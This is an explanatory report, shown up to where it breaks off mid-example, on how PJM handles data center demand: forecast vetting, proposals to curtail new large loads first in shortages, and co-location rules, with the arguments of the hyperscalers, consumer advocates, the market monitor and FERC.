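# The Data Center Coalition, Amazon, Google and Microsoft in PJM's debates over data center power

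## How PJM counts future demand, and why the data center companies want a stricter forecast

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity markets for about 67 million people in all or part of 13 US states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, DC. It keeps the grid stable from minute to minute and works to ensure that enough power plants will be available a few years from now. Local utilities and retail suppliers, not PJM, sell power to households, under state regulation. Ensuring future supply has become hard because developers want to add data centers, the buildings full of servers behind cloud computing and AI, faster than anyone is adding power plants.

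Amazon, Google and Microsoft are "hyperscalers", companies that run some of the largest data centers, and they take part in PJM's debates under their own names. The Data Center Coalition (DCC), a trade association, represents data center owners, operators and large tenants. Its filings do not necessarily reflect the view of each member.

PJM's members, who include utilities, power plant owners and consumer advocates, debate and vote on proposals. PJM's board then decides what to file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve changes to PJM's rules. States regulate retail service, including how a utility connects a data center. In August 2025 the board opened a Critical Issue Fast Path (CIFP) to decide how PJM should handle very large new customers. A CIFP is a faster version of PJM's usual process, and the members' vote in it is only advisory. The companies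 used this one to argue, among other things, that PJM was counting too many data centers.

### From a planned data center to everyone's capacity price

PJM has no queue for new customers (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*). A developer applies to the local utility, which tells PJM about the project. Each year, PJM asks utilities for information in July, receives their answers in September, evaluates them during the autumn and publishes its forecast in January (Mooney, 2025, *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*). To make the forecast, PJM first projects ordinary demand from past energy use, then adds "large load adjustments" for projects that past use doesn't reflect (PJM, 2025, letter to Maryland's consumer advocate).

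The forecast peak becomes a reliability requirement, the amount of capacity PJM needs to keep the risk of blackouts to about one event in ten years. For the year that starts in June 2028, PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a requirement of 156,013 megawatts (MW) and a conversion factor of 0.9401, which together imply a forecast peak of about 165,950 MW:

165,950 MW × 0.9401 ≈ 156,013 MW

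The factor is below one, even though the target includes a 20% reserve, because PJM credits each plant only with its accredited capacity, the part of its full capacity that PJM expects to be available when the system is under most strain. Averaged over all plants, that part is a little under 80%.

PJM then holds a capacity auction, in which plant owners offer to be available in the delivery year and customers offer to cut their use when asked, which is called demand response. PJM buys along a demand curve drawn around the requirement and pays every accepted seller in an area the same price. A higher forecast moves the curve outward, and if supply is tight, PJM has to accept more expensive offers. Existing plants receive the higher price too, so a forecast of new data centers can raise a household's bill even if its own use has not changed.

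In the July 2026 auction for 2028/29, PJM (2026) bought 138,318 MW at $325 per MW-day. That price was a ceiling, part of a cap and floor that PJM had agreed with the governors and FERC. Over a year the purchase comes to

138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $16.4 billion

and each extra dollar on the price adds about $50 million. Customers do not pay the whole $16.4 billion at the auction price, since some utilities own plants or have bought capacity under separate contracts. Utilities outside the auction secured another 10,864 MW for their own customers. Even with that amount included, PJM ended 6,831 MW short of its requirement. It had missed the previous year's requirement by about 6,500 MW, the first region-wide shortfall in its history.

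Capacity prices were far lower before data center growth reached the auctions. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports prices of $28.92 for 2024/25, $269.92 for the following year, and more than $320 after that. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* cites PJM officials as saying that the July auction would have cleared at $554.72 without the cap. At that price, the same megawatts would have cost about $28 billion.

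Data centers dominate the demand growth that has built up over several forecasts, but they do not account for all of the increase in the capacity requirement in any single year. The requirement rose by 3,613 MW between the last two auctions. The forecast peak rose by only 1,374.5 MW, mostly from large loads, which explains about 1,270 MW of the increase. The rest came from a higher conversion factor. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the market monitor, the independent firm Monitoring Analytics, attributed to data centers $6.3 billion of the July 2026 total and nearly half of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions.

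### What a duplicate does

Suppose a developer wants to build one 1,000 MW data center and is still deciding between two sites. It applies to the utility at each site, and both utilities report the full project to PJM. If PJM accepts both reports, its forecast rises by 2,000 MW for a data center that will use at most 1,000 MW, and its capacity requirement includes 940 MW that nobody will need. At $325 per MW-day, that extra capacity costs about $112 million a year. If more expensive offers were still available in the market, the double-counted demand would also raise the price of all other capacity, and each $1 increase per MW-day would add $50 million a year.

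In July 2026, the second report could not have changed the price, because the price had already reached the cap. It would instead have added 940 MW to the shortfall, which PJM plans to fill through a Reliability Backstop Procurement, a one-time purchase on contracts of up to 15 years. Customers could therefore pay for a phantom data center's unneeded capacity for up to 15 years, compared with one year in an ordinary auction.

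Nobody has a good count of the duplicate requests. Commentary in RTO Insider quoted a former senior director at Google who thought there could be five to ten times more connection requests than data centers under construction, and added that PJM's 2025 forecast had only minimally reduced the numbers utilities supplied. Requests to utilities are not the same as megawatts in a forecast, so the ratio indicates at best how easy it is to request a connection.

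### The companies' proposal

Amazon, Google and Microsoft proposed their answer on October 1, 2025, with the power plant owners Calpine, Constellation and Talen, in *Joint Stakeholder Options* (2025). The forecasting text has three parts and stayed the same in the group's final version of November 19, the *Joint Stakeholder Package* (2025).

PJM should include a large new load only if the customer has made a "meaningful/verifiable commitment". The group gave four examples: a signed service agreement with the utility, credit or collateral, a financially significant investment in infrastructure, or a long-term contract for power supply.

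PJM should also correct its modeling assumptions about ramp-up and utilization, and remove duplicates from its forecast. Data centers fill with servers over years, so a forecast that assumes full use on opening day is too high in the early years. Many also never draw all the power they reserve.

The last step is a "reality check" on the total, because even if each project looks sound by itself, together they may exceed what the industry can build. The group suggested that PJM check the total against the past success rate of large projects, the supply of chips and outside market studies. It also suggested that PJM and the utilities exchange information with the customers.

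The DCC adopted this almost word for word in the *Joint Proposal For CIFP LLA* (2025), dated November 6, which credits the six companies. Its partners in the proposal were the governors of Pennsylvania, Virginia, New Jersey and Maryland and the utilities Exelon and PPL. It is unusual for an industry to agree this closely with officials who answer to the voters paying for its growth.

The companies stood to gain from a lower forecast in three ways. It would reduce the price of capacity, which at the July price costs roughly $112 million a year for a 1,000 MW data center. It would also shrink the projected shortfall, weakening the case for cutting off new data centers first in an emergency. PJM had proposed doing so in August 2025, and the companies opposed it. Finally, the companies wanted a backstop purchase only in years when the auction secured less than 98% of the requirement, and a lower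 forecast would have made that less likely. The July 2026 auction secured about 96%, but with the same supply, a forecast some 4,000 MW lower would have been enough to avoid the trigger.

The tests of commitment also favor particular firms. Amazon can post collateral more easily than a speculative developer with an option on farmland. A long-term contract with an existing plant counts as evidence of commitment, which helps Calpine, Constellation and Talen because they own such plants and can sell power from them. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but the companies' support for it is weak evidence that PJM's forecast was too high, because they had reason to want a lower one anyway.

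### The consumer advocate's case

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which has no data centers to build, provided better evidence. On October 14, 2025, in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast*, it added up the demand utilities had just asked PJM to include in its 2026 forecast. Their requests for 2030 came to about 60 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts), compared with about 33 GW in the forecast PJM had published that January. For comparison, the office noted that Maryland's own peak is about 12 GW.

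The office then ran something close to the companies' reality check. The US Department of Energy expected about 50 GW of new data center demand nationwide by 2030, some 15 GW of it in PJM. At around $30 billion per gigawatt, the 32 GW that utilities had requested for 2028 would take about $1 trillion of investment in PJM alone, while reports put the 2025 US data center spending of the five largest builders at $325 billion. The office thought it inconceivable that a region with a fifth of the country's population would attract so much. Population is a poor measure, since PJM is the largest data center market. But even without the population argument, 60 GW in PJM exceeds the 50 GW forecast for the whole country, so it cannot be right unless the national forecasts are badly low.

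The companies attributed the excess to duplicate requests and poor assumptions, but the office pointed to utilities, which earn a regulated return on the transmission lines they build and can recover the cost from existing customers if the data centers never come. It therefore wanted uniform standards open to every stakeholder, with milestones such as control of the site. The companies' text has no comparable demand for openness and relies partly on exchanges between customers, utilities and PJM.

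The market monitor also found that forecasts of future data centers had raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centers had raised them by only 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association in *Utility Load Forecasts of Unbuilt Data Centers Costing Customers $47 Billion* (2026). Most of the cost attributed to data centers therefore comes from forecasts. Those forecasts could still be accurate, because the unbuilt data centers may well be built by 2028.

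Some evidence suggests that PJM can also count too low. In a May 2026 accuracy report, PJM (2026) compared its forecast of data centers' peak use in July 2025 with the actual figure. In the four utility zones with data, data centers used 8,167 MW against a forecast of 7,566 MW, so the forecast was about 7% short. Nearly all of the gap was in Dominion's zone in Virginia. *Questions for PJM Subject Matter Experts* (Sussler, 2026), written for the Maryland office, welcomed the report as an advance on earlier practice. However, the report tests a forecast made only six months ahead, when most of the buildings already stood. The disputes over phantom projects concern demand three to ten years out, which cannot be measured yet. Still, the result suggests a danger in the companies' remedy. If PJM leaves out a data center that then opens on time, it will have bought no capacity for it, and the whole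 region will bear the risk.

### The vote and the board's decision

The CIFP ended in November 2025 with twelve proposals, one of them from PJM's staff. None won a supermajority in the members' advisory vote, according to *Planning*, a chapter of PJM's 2025 annual report. Members voted on whole packages that also covered emergency cutoffs and new supply, so the result is weak evidence of how they viewed the forecasting ideas.

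PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), dated January 16, then ordered staff to make four improvements in time for the 2027 forecast: review by the states, treatment of duplicate requests, more use of outside reviewers and greater transparency. The board attributed the changes to PJM's staff proposal and to earlier work in the Load Analysis Subcommittee, where PJM and its stakeholders discuss forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much the companies' package added. The companies did get most of what they had asked for. The right-hand column below draws on PJM's *Inputs and Modeling* (2026) and on PJM Inside Lines.

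| The companies' request | PJM's practice in the 2026 and 2027 forecasts |
|---|---|
| Count only loads with a verifiable commitment | Near-term years require a firm commitment, such as a service or construction agreement; later years may include non-firm projects |
| Correct ramp-up and utilization | A ramp of at least 36 months and 70% utilization in the 2026 forecast, with further refinement for 2027 |
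| Remove duplicates | Utilities must ask customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere |
| Apply a reality check | A national cross-check in 2026; for 2027, a review by the consulting firm Charles River Associates |

The largest difference, shown in the first row, is that the companies' text would apply the commitment test to every year, while PJM applies it only to the years that affect the next auctions. PJM's forecast for later years, which it uses to plan transmission lines, can still include non-firm projects.

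The check for duplicates looks like the weakest of the four. It relies on the developer's answer to a utility's question, and a developer who is still choosing between sites has little reason to disclose that.

The board disagreed with those who hoped to lower prices by taking new data centers out of the capacity market. It expected supply to be so tight that the price would probably stay at the top of the demand curve even without them, and it thought removing them would only shift costs to existing customers.

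### Two rounds of cuts

The first stricter forecast appeared two days before the board's letter. PJM cut its expected peak for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW, or 2.6%, according to PA Environment Daily (2026), partly because it had vetted data centers and partly because it had lowered its assumptions about the economy and electric vehicles. The Altoona Mirror, in *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026), reported that for the near term PJM had counted only projects with firm commitments, to screen out "ghost projects" reported to several utilities. PJM raised its long-term forecast at the same time, to about 222 GW in 2036.

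At the factor of 0.9401, the 4.4 GW cut in forecast demand lowered the requirement in the July auction by about 4,100 MW. Under the old forecast, PJM would have been nearly 11,000 MW short instead of 6,831. The price would have been $325 either way, so the stricter count saved customers nothing at that auction. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted in Utility Dive, read the revisions as "pushouts/delays, NOT weakness in demand", rather than as evidence of phantom demand.

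The second round had a much larger effect. PJM had planned to take offers for the backstop purchase from September 30, 2026, but postponed it after FERC approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). During the delay, utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads. The target had been 6,800 MW, to be bought on long contracts, but Jefferies analysts estimate that the purchase could now be as small as 630 MW, a fall of about 90% within months (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

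This is the best support the companies' argument has received. If PJM had gone ahead on schedule, it might have committed customers for up to 15 years to capacity that the utilities no longer thought necessary. But it is not clear that stricter vetting caused the drop in the forecasts. Ascend Analytics, in *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process*, had predicted in the spring that forecasts might become more conservative because PJM's plan would charge utilities for capacity according to their load growth. On that explanation, the utilities lowered their forecasts mainly to reduce those charges, rather than because they had tested projects' commitment more strictly. Local opposition may also have contributed. The Maryland Office of People’s Counsel, in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), had pointed in August to a worsening climate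 for data center approvals. The total also doesn't show whose projects dropped out, or whether they were cancelled or only delayed. If they were delayed, PJM will face the same demand in a later auction.

The smaller shortfall does make the price more sensitive to the forecast. When PJM was 6,831 MW short, it could have removed thousands of megawatts from the forecast and the price would have stayed at the cap. At 630 MW short, a modest further reduction could lower the price, and the board's January expectation may no longer hold. The next auction, for 2029/30, is due in December 2026, but PJM will not publish the newly vetted forecast until January 2027. As of November 20, PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page showed no final figures for large loads. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported on November 19 that state consumer advocates and the market monitor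 have asked PJM to delay the auction until it has cut data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead in December could cost consumers billions of dollars.

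## Who is cut off first in a shortage, and the objection to singling out data centers

A more accurate forecast changes how much capacity PJM buys, but it does not determine who loses power if the region runs short. In an emergency, PJM first calls on customers signed up for demand response. It then runs every available plant at its maximum and lowers voltage. The last step is manual load shed, in which utilities disconnect customers to prevent a wider collapse. PJM tells each utility how much to cut, and the utility chooses where. PJM's instructions do not distinguish between new data centers and longtime customers.

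PJM proposed to change that in August 2025, retreated after broad opposition, and returned with a similar idea a year later.

### How non-capacity-backed load would have worked

PJM called its first version non-capacity-backed load (NCBL). Two PJM executives, Bresler and Horger (2025), presented it to members on August 18, 2025, in *Large Load Additions PJM Conceptual Proposal and Request for Member Feedback*. Pennsylvania's consumer advocate set out the steps in its response, one of dozens that PJM published together in *Critical Issue Fast Path*.

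The concept covered new loads above 50 MW. PJM would compare the supply in its capacity auction with the reliability requirement, and if supply was sufficient, nothing would change. If supply fell short, PJM would ask new large loads to volunteer to be cut off early. PJM would buy no capacity for the volunteers, and they would pay for none.

If too few volunteered, PJM would divide the remaining amount among areas according to their new large loads. Local utilities and suppliers would then assign it to customers. Large loads that brought their own generation or signed up for demand response would get credit for it, and "critical" loads would be exempt. PJM would then lower its requirement to match the available supply.

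The shortfall in the July 2026 auction gives an idea of the scale. At that auction's conversion factor, it corresponds to

6,831 MW ÷ 0.9401 ≈ 7,270 MW

of peak demand. PJM would have needed roughly that much new data center load to go without capacity, willingly or not.

During a shortage, PJM would have ordered utilities to cut NCBL before it called on pre-emergency demand response, the first group of customers paid to reduce their use. The power plant owner Vistra found it strange to cut customers involuntarily before turning to paid volunteers. One reason for this sequence, however, is that demand response customers still pay for capacity to cover their full demand, while NCBL customers would have paid for none.

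### Whether PJM has the authority

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to buyers who resell the power) and leaves retail sales to the states. PJM's powers derive from FERC's, so PJM cannot do what FERC could not.

The DCC argued in its comments of August 27, 2025 that NCBL crosses this jurisdictional boundary. Some data centers already have agreements, approved by state commissions, that entitle them to firm service, which the utility may not routinely interrupt. PJM would have made part of that service interruptible. Microsoft made the same argument in its own letter, and Google endorsed the DCC's concerns about mandatory NCBL. Amazon objected in its letter to unequal treatment of customers and to the effect on PJM's markets, but did not raise jurisdiction.

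Exelon made the fullest legal case, arguing that states have always decided whether a retail customer gets firm or interruptible service, and that state commissions already approve interruptible rates. PJM had planned to rely on a national reliability standard that requires utilities to follow PJM's operating instructions. Exelon accepted that PJM can order cuts to prevent a collapse, but argued that it cannot use the standard to arrange cuts to one class of customers in advance as a substitute for having enough capacity. A utility could face federal penalties if it ignored PJM and state penalties if it obeyed, because state law requires it to serve its customers.

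PJM replied on September 15 that it would assign each utility or supplier only a total amount of interruptible demand, and the utility or supplier would choose the customers (Horger (2025), in *Large Load Additions Stakeholder Feedback*). PJM already divides capacity costs this way. But PJM did not address the change in those customers' service. A utility told to find 500 MW of interruptible demand would still have to make some retail customer interruptible, whether or not its state had approved such a service.

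This is the companies' strongest objection, because parties with different interests accepted parts of it. East Kentucky Power Cooperative thought PJM could not mandate less firm service, though PJM could put obligations on the suppliers in its capacity market. The market monitor, who blamed data centers for the shortage, wrote that PJM lacks the authority to order highly specific cutoffs. Sue Glatz and Abe Silverman, who commented as individuals, believed PJM did have the authority, but even they advised it to seek the states' agreement or let each state choose.

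But the argument is only about who may decide. It does not give data centers a right to firm service, and Exelon itself noted that a state commission could require a data center to take interruptible service.

### When different treatment becomes undue discrimination

The Federal Power Act forbids any "undue preference or advantage" and any unreasonable difference in rates or service. Talen, citing federal court decisions, explained that treating customers differently is undue discrimination only when they are similarly situated, so that there is no reason for the difference.

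The DCC called NCBL unduly discriminatory on its face and said PJM had given no defensible reason for the new class of service. Amazon objected to a "two-tiered system" that would burden large customers without regard to their different businesses. Vistra gave more of the reasoning, arguing that a shortage results from all demand, old and new, and that a federal appeals court has held that continuing customers cause costs just as new ones do. On this view, a household has no better claim to an existing power plant than a new data center, unless someone has contracted for the plant's capacity on the household's behalf.

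The market monitor replied that large data centers are a separate class because of their effect on other customers. It calculated that data center load had raised the revenue from the 2025/26 capacity auction by $9.3 billion, or 174%. In its view, letting data centers connect without new supply would discriminate against all other customers. The monitor was defending its own proposal to require new data centers to bring new generation, but the same reasoning could support NCBL.

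The monitor has the stronger argument when a data center is compared with a household, because a single data center can use as much power as a city, and many have backup generators. Talen's objection is more convincing when two data centers are compared. If two identical 300 MW data centers stood side by side, one opened in 2026 and the other in 2028, they would put the same strain on the grid, but only the newer one could lose power early.

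The best answer is probably that the later developer could choose its site, equipment and power contracts knowing the rule, while the earlier one had already built. That answer works better for a fixed cutoff date than for PJM's original design, in which the amount of mandatory NCBL would vary from auction to auction. Glatz and Silverman recommended making every new large load after a certain date non-firm, partly so that PJM would not have to explain why one new data center got capacity and another did not.

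PJM had set the size threshold at 50 MW to match the data it collects for its forecast, but Delaware's utility regulator warned that a developer could avoid the rule by filing several requests for 49.9 MW. PJM's industrial customers wanted a voluntary version open to existing and smaller loads, which would have removed much of the discrimination problem.

### What a customer would have had to do

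The DCC also complained that its members could not tell what NCBL would require of them, because PJM had not specified how quickly they would have to cut their power use, by what means, or how the cuts would be measured. Google wanted a definition of the exempt "critical" loads. The Pennsylvania consumer advocate, which wanted more protection for households, had many of the same questions. It asked whether each data center would have its own circuit breaker, what penalty a data center would pay for failing to cut its use, and what would happen if its backup generators failed.

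Earthjustice and the Natural Resources Defense Council asked what a 1 MW NCBL obligation meant. It could mean an immediate drop of 1 MW, or disconnecting a site whose summer peak is 1 MW. If the site uses less in winter, disconnecting it then would free less than 1 MW.

These fair questions were reasons to finish the design rather than abandon it. PJM had called the plan a concept and asked for comments within nine days. The DCC had a stronger complaint about the schedule, which left five meetings before a planned FERC filing in December.

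The DCC also called it illogical to count a data center when planning transmission lines but not when buying capacity. Horger answered that the lines must be able to carry the load safely, while NCBL addressed only a shortage of generation. The different treatment is consistent, since a data center would use the lines all year and lose power only in an emergency. But accepting NCBL would not have helped a developer whose obstacle was a missing transmission line.

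Microsoft raised a more serious economic problem, that removing new demand from PJM's auction would give investors a weaker signal to build the plants that would end the shortage. Plant owners such as Calpine and LS Power, which had an obvious interest in higher prices, agreed. PJM expected the price to stay above what a new plant needs to earn from the capacity market. It added that the risk of being cut off might push data centers to arrange new supply more effectively than a high price would. Nobody had evidence on that point, because no large data center in PJM had yet faced such a choice.

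### The companies' alternatives

Google came closest to accepting PJM's idea. Its comments offered a three-step test for the 2028/29 and 2029/30 delivery years:

1. A large load with a signed service agreement with its utility would be exempt.
2. So would one with a contract for power from any plant in PJM's territory.
3. The rest would have to bring new generation, join demand response or volunteer for NCBL. PJM could impose NCBL only on those that did none of these.

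Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, noted that most large loads in the 2028/29 auction already had service agreements, so the first step of Google's test would have exempted them. The second step would have accepted a contract with an existing plant, which adds nothing to the region's supply. The test was a reasonable way to protect customers who had made firm commitments, but it would have left few data centers to cut off in the years it covered.

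The companies' main alternative was voluntary. PJM's demand response rules require a participant to be available for an unlimited number of hours. Google had just agreed with an Indiana utility to reduce some machine learning work at its Fort Wayne data center when the grid needed it, but it could do so for only a limited number of hours. The companies therefore proposed new forms of demand response, limited to 24 or 100 hours a year:

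24 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 0.3% of the year

100 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1.1% of the year

The DCC, four governors and two utilities also made "enhanced demand flexibility" one of the three parts of their *Joint Proposal For CIFP LLA*.

A Duke University study offers a rough test of these limits. It estimated that PJM could add 18,000 MW of new load if that load gave up an average of 0.5% of its annual energy. Shutting down completely for 24 hours a year would give up only 0.3%, which is too little. A 100-hour limit would allow up to 1.1%, but it could still be too short if the grid needed small reductions spread over several hundred hours. Enchanted Rock, a company that sells on-site gas generators, cited the study in its comments but said that the question needed more robust analysis.

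The larger weakness is that participation would be voluntary. If the region were 7,000 MW short and data centers offered 1,000 MW, PJM would still have to disconnect other customers in a severe emergency. Demand response also counts as supply in the auction, so other customers would help pay the data centers for their flexibility. Under NCBL, the data centers would have received only an exemption from capacity charges.

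The companies also proposed using data centers' backup generators at a new emergency step, 9A, just before manual load shed, whereas NCBL would have come near the start of the sequence. The later timing suits the companies, but air quality rules are a separate reason for it. Earthjustice and the Natural Resources Defense Council pointed out that many states allow emergency generators to run only when utility power fails. They wanted PJM to use these generators only after it had warned of imminent load shed, which is close to the companies' position. The DCC added that not every site has enough backup power, and that fuel deliveries and emissions limits restrict how long generators can run.

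PJM moved toward the voluntary approach within weeks. In mid-September it still insisted on a mandatory element to ensure enough participation. On October 1, *Large Load Additions CIFP Update* (Horger, 2025) reported "clear, overall stakeholder concern" about mandatory NCBL and presented a revised proposal that emphasized customers' own choices. The November version, *PJM CIFP Package Stage 3 Large Load Additions* (Horger, 2025), offered more flexible demand products and left the question of who should lose power first for further review.

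### The monitor's case for making data centers wait

The market monitor also opposed NCBL, but because it thought PJM was being too generous to data centers. It argued that capacity provides energy in all 8,760 hours of the year, so a data center cut off only in emergencies still relies on plants that other customers pay for. The data center also pushes up energy prices when it is running.

The monitor doubted that data centers would accept the arrangement in any case. If PJM added 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 MW of load without matching capacity, it wrote, "the expected frequency of interruptions will increase significantly". Data centers want power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Utility Dive reported this as a reason the plan was not viable. Backup generators weaken this objection, since they can keep servers running when a data center loses grid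 power. But they help less as interruptions become longer and more frequent, and the DCC had already warned about the generators' limits.

The same reasoning counts against the companies' position. Adding load without adding capacity makes shortages more frequent whatever rule PJM adopts. NCBL would have concentrated the interruptions on new data centers, while the existing procedure can spread them across all customers.

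In November 2025 the monitor took the argument to FERC in a complaint (docket EL26-30), maintaining that PJM may refuse to connect load that it cannot serve reliably. The DCC asked FERC to dismiss the complaint, and FERC denied it. PJM had told members in September that it had no jurisdiction over connecting new load and could not require data centers to bring generation (Horger). With refusal ruled out, the order in which customers would be cut off in a shortage became more important.

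### The return of the idea in 2026

In June 2026 the DCC proposed its own version of early curtailment. States could choose to create classes of interruptible customers, and utilities would cut those customers' power use when PJM signaled. The proposal fits the DCC's jurisdiction argument well, because the state would define the service and the utility would carry it out.

On August 13, 2026, PJM filed a different plan with FERC, the Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS), which it had earlier called "connect and manage". PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) describes a registry of all existing and new loads of at least 50 MW, with details of their location and backup generation. PJM would use the registry to work out how much demand it could cut in each utility's area. According to Power Magazine, the service would at first apply to large loads that start operating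 after June 1, 2027, and only to the part of their demand not covered by new capacity.

| | NCBL, August 2025 | IRAS, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | New loads above a 50 MW threshold | Loads of at least 50 MW that start after June 1, 2027 |
| Demand exposed to early cuts | Volunteers first, then amounts assigned to each area | The part not covered by new supply |
| Treatment in the capacity auction | Left out when supply falls short | Uncovered part left out from the 2029/30 auction |
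| Place in an emergency | Before pre-emergency demand response | Before pre-emergency demand response |
| Who identifies the customers | Utilities and suppliers | States and utilities |

IRAS addresses some of the 2025 objections. A developer can tell from the start date whether the rule applies, and can reduce its exposure by bringing new supply. All new large loads face the same rule, much as Glatz and Silverman had recommended. Because states and utilities have a role, it is also harder to argue that PJM is choosing which retail customers to disconnect.

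But PJM would still decide which category of customer is cut off first, so Exelon's jurisdiction argument applies here too. The problem of the two identical data centers also remains, with a date in June 2027 now separating them.

The DCC's plan avoids more of the legal risk but offers less protection. A shortage can affect the whole region, but the DCC would let each state decide whether to take part. A state competing for data centers would have a reason to stay out, keep its own data centers on firm service and rely on its neighbors to make the cuts. IRAS avoids this problem by making early curtailment the default everywhere in PJM.

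PJM proposed to leave new large loads without their own supply out of the capacity auction, so that they would not raise wholesale costs for everyone else. This was a reversal, since PJM's board had argued in January against taking new data centers out of the auction. States and utilities would decide how to divide the retail costs, and data centers might receive credit for the cuts they make.

PJM asked FERC to accept the filing within 60 days, the American Public Power Association reported. The change would first apply to the next auction, for 2029/30. Under IRAS, PJM would no longer buy capacity for the uncovered load, so each additional data center without new supply would make early cuts more likely for the others without it. To avoid those cuts, a developer would have to bring its own new supply.

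## Connecting with a dedicated power supply

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, 2026, including IRAS and the accompanying "bring your own new capacity" rules. It found that curtailing large loads that lack matching new generation would intrude on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The DCC had made the same two objections to NCBL a year earlier. For now, PJM can no longer use the threat of early cuts to make data centers bring their own supply. Some data centers want their own supply anyway because it can get them power sooner.

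### Building beside a power plant

An ordinary data center takes power from a utility's lines, which the utility may need years to strengthen first. A co-located data center connects to a power plant's equipment, on the plant's side of its connection to PJM's grid. Its power doesn't cross the transmission system, so the developer may not have to wait for new lines.

Co-location at existing plants was also faster because it received a lighter review. PJM checked it through a "necessary study", which Sue Glatz and Abe Silverman told FERC was meant for routine changes to a generator. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2025) summarizes their comments.

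The plant and the data center normally remain synchronized with the grid. If a reactor trips, the servers keep drawing power, which the grid has to supply at once unless switches disconnect them. PJM told FERC that it would probably be unable to serve such a load until it had planned and upgraded the system. It also expected political pressure to keep the data center running anyway.

Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, proposed "fully isolated" data centers, with equipment that makes it physically impossible for them to draw power from the grid. When the plant stops, the data center must stop too or use its own backup. But the plant still depends on the grid. The market monitor argued that the plant could not serve the data center without a grid, and ITC, a transmission company, noted that many nuclear plants cannot adjust to a fluctuating load. Constellation replied that an isolated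 data center would not increase the amount of balancing service PJM buys. Most of the money at stake was in transmission charges; one speaker at FERC's November 2024 conference put support services such as balancing at about 2% of the cost.

### Amazon at Susquehanna

In 2024 the power company Talen sold Amazon a 960 MW data center campus beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with a direct connection to the plant (World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*). The existing agreement with PJM allowed the plant to send the campus 300 MW, and Talen wanted to raise the limit to 480 MW. The utilities AEP and Exelon objected that Amazon would avoid paying its share of transmission costs, Latitude Media reported. FERC rejected the increase in November 2024.

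PJM's transmission owners later estimated that a 1,000 MW co-located load in Commonwealth Edison's territory, around Chicago, would avoid about $253 million a year in transmission charges. That is more than twice what capacity for the same load costs at the July 2026 auction price. Rates differ by area, but at Commonwealth Edison's rate the 480 MW at Susquehanna would avoid

480 MW × $253,000 per MW ≈ $121 million a year

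Whether other customers would lose that much depends on what Amazon would have done otherwise. If it would have connected through the local utility, they would lose its contribution to the cost of lines they would have to pay for anyway. If it would have built outside PJM, they would never have received that contribution.

Amazon and Talen then restructured the deal. Talen Energy (2025) announced on June 11, 2025 that the campus would move to a "front-of-the-meter" arrangement, in which Susquehanna sells its power into PJM's grid and the utility PPL delivers it to Amazon. The companies planned to switch during a refueling outage in spring 2026. PPL's president welcomed the "significant transmission charges" that large customers pay.

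The new contract addresses the utilities' complaint but adds no supply. It covers up to 1,920 MW of Talen's 2,200 MW of nuclear capacity through 2042, from a plant that already served the region. Talen and Amazon said they would explore new small reactors and pursue more output from the existing ones, but they did not commit to an amount or a date.

### The companies' case for paying only for what they use

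Google and Amazon were among 37 parties that commented to FERC in December 2024. *Big tech and utilities push FERC for power plant policy* (Camacho, 2024) reported that they assured FERC they could pay for power from adjacent plants and improve reliability at the same time. Amazon argued that a data center served behind a plant's meter takes no transmission service and should pay no network transmission charges. Google supported studies to ensure that co-location did not harm reliability. The DCC favored charges based on net load, the power a site takes from the grid, while the market monitor wanted them based on gross load, which also includes power from the adjacent plant.

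FERC opened docket EL25-49 in February 2025 to decide whether PJM's rules for co-location were adequate. In its comments of April 23, the Data Center Coalition (2025) said renewed interest in co-location was a symptom of strain in the planning process, not its cause. It opposed treating every co-located data center as "network load", which would make them all pay for full use of the grid. It wanted PJM to consider instead how much each site relied on the grid, which services it used and how it was metered. The coalition accepted that data centers should pay for the upgrades they needed, and asked for 90 days of settlement talks.

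The transmission owners answered that a data center relies on the grid as long as its generator does, even if the data center rarely draws power from it. That argument is reasonable for a data center that expects the grid to take over when its plant fails, because someone has to build and maintain the lines for this backup. It is weaker if the data center gives up the backup, and PJM had no service designed for such a customer.

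The DCC's "symptom" argument is stronger for transmission than for generation. A data center beside a plant may well need fewer new lines. But if the plant already exists, the data center takes power that was available to everyone else, and PJM has to replace it just as if the data center had connected elsewhere.

### Three ways to reserve less from the grid

In its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding* of December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable, partly because they offered no service suited to co-located customers "willing and able to limit their use of the transmission system". FERC told PJM to create three new services alongside its ordinary network service. It also told PJM to explain how new plants serving co-located data centers could connect sooner, for example by using spare capacity at an existing connection.

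Suppose a 500 MW data center is beside its own 500 MW gas plant, which usually supplies all its power. Under ordinary network service, the data center still pays for 500 MW of grid access.

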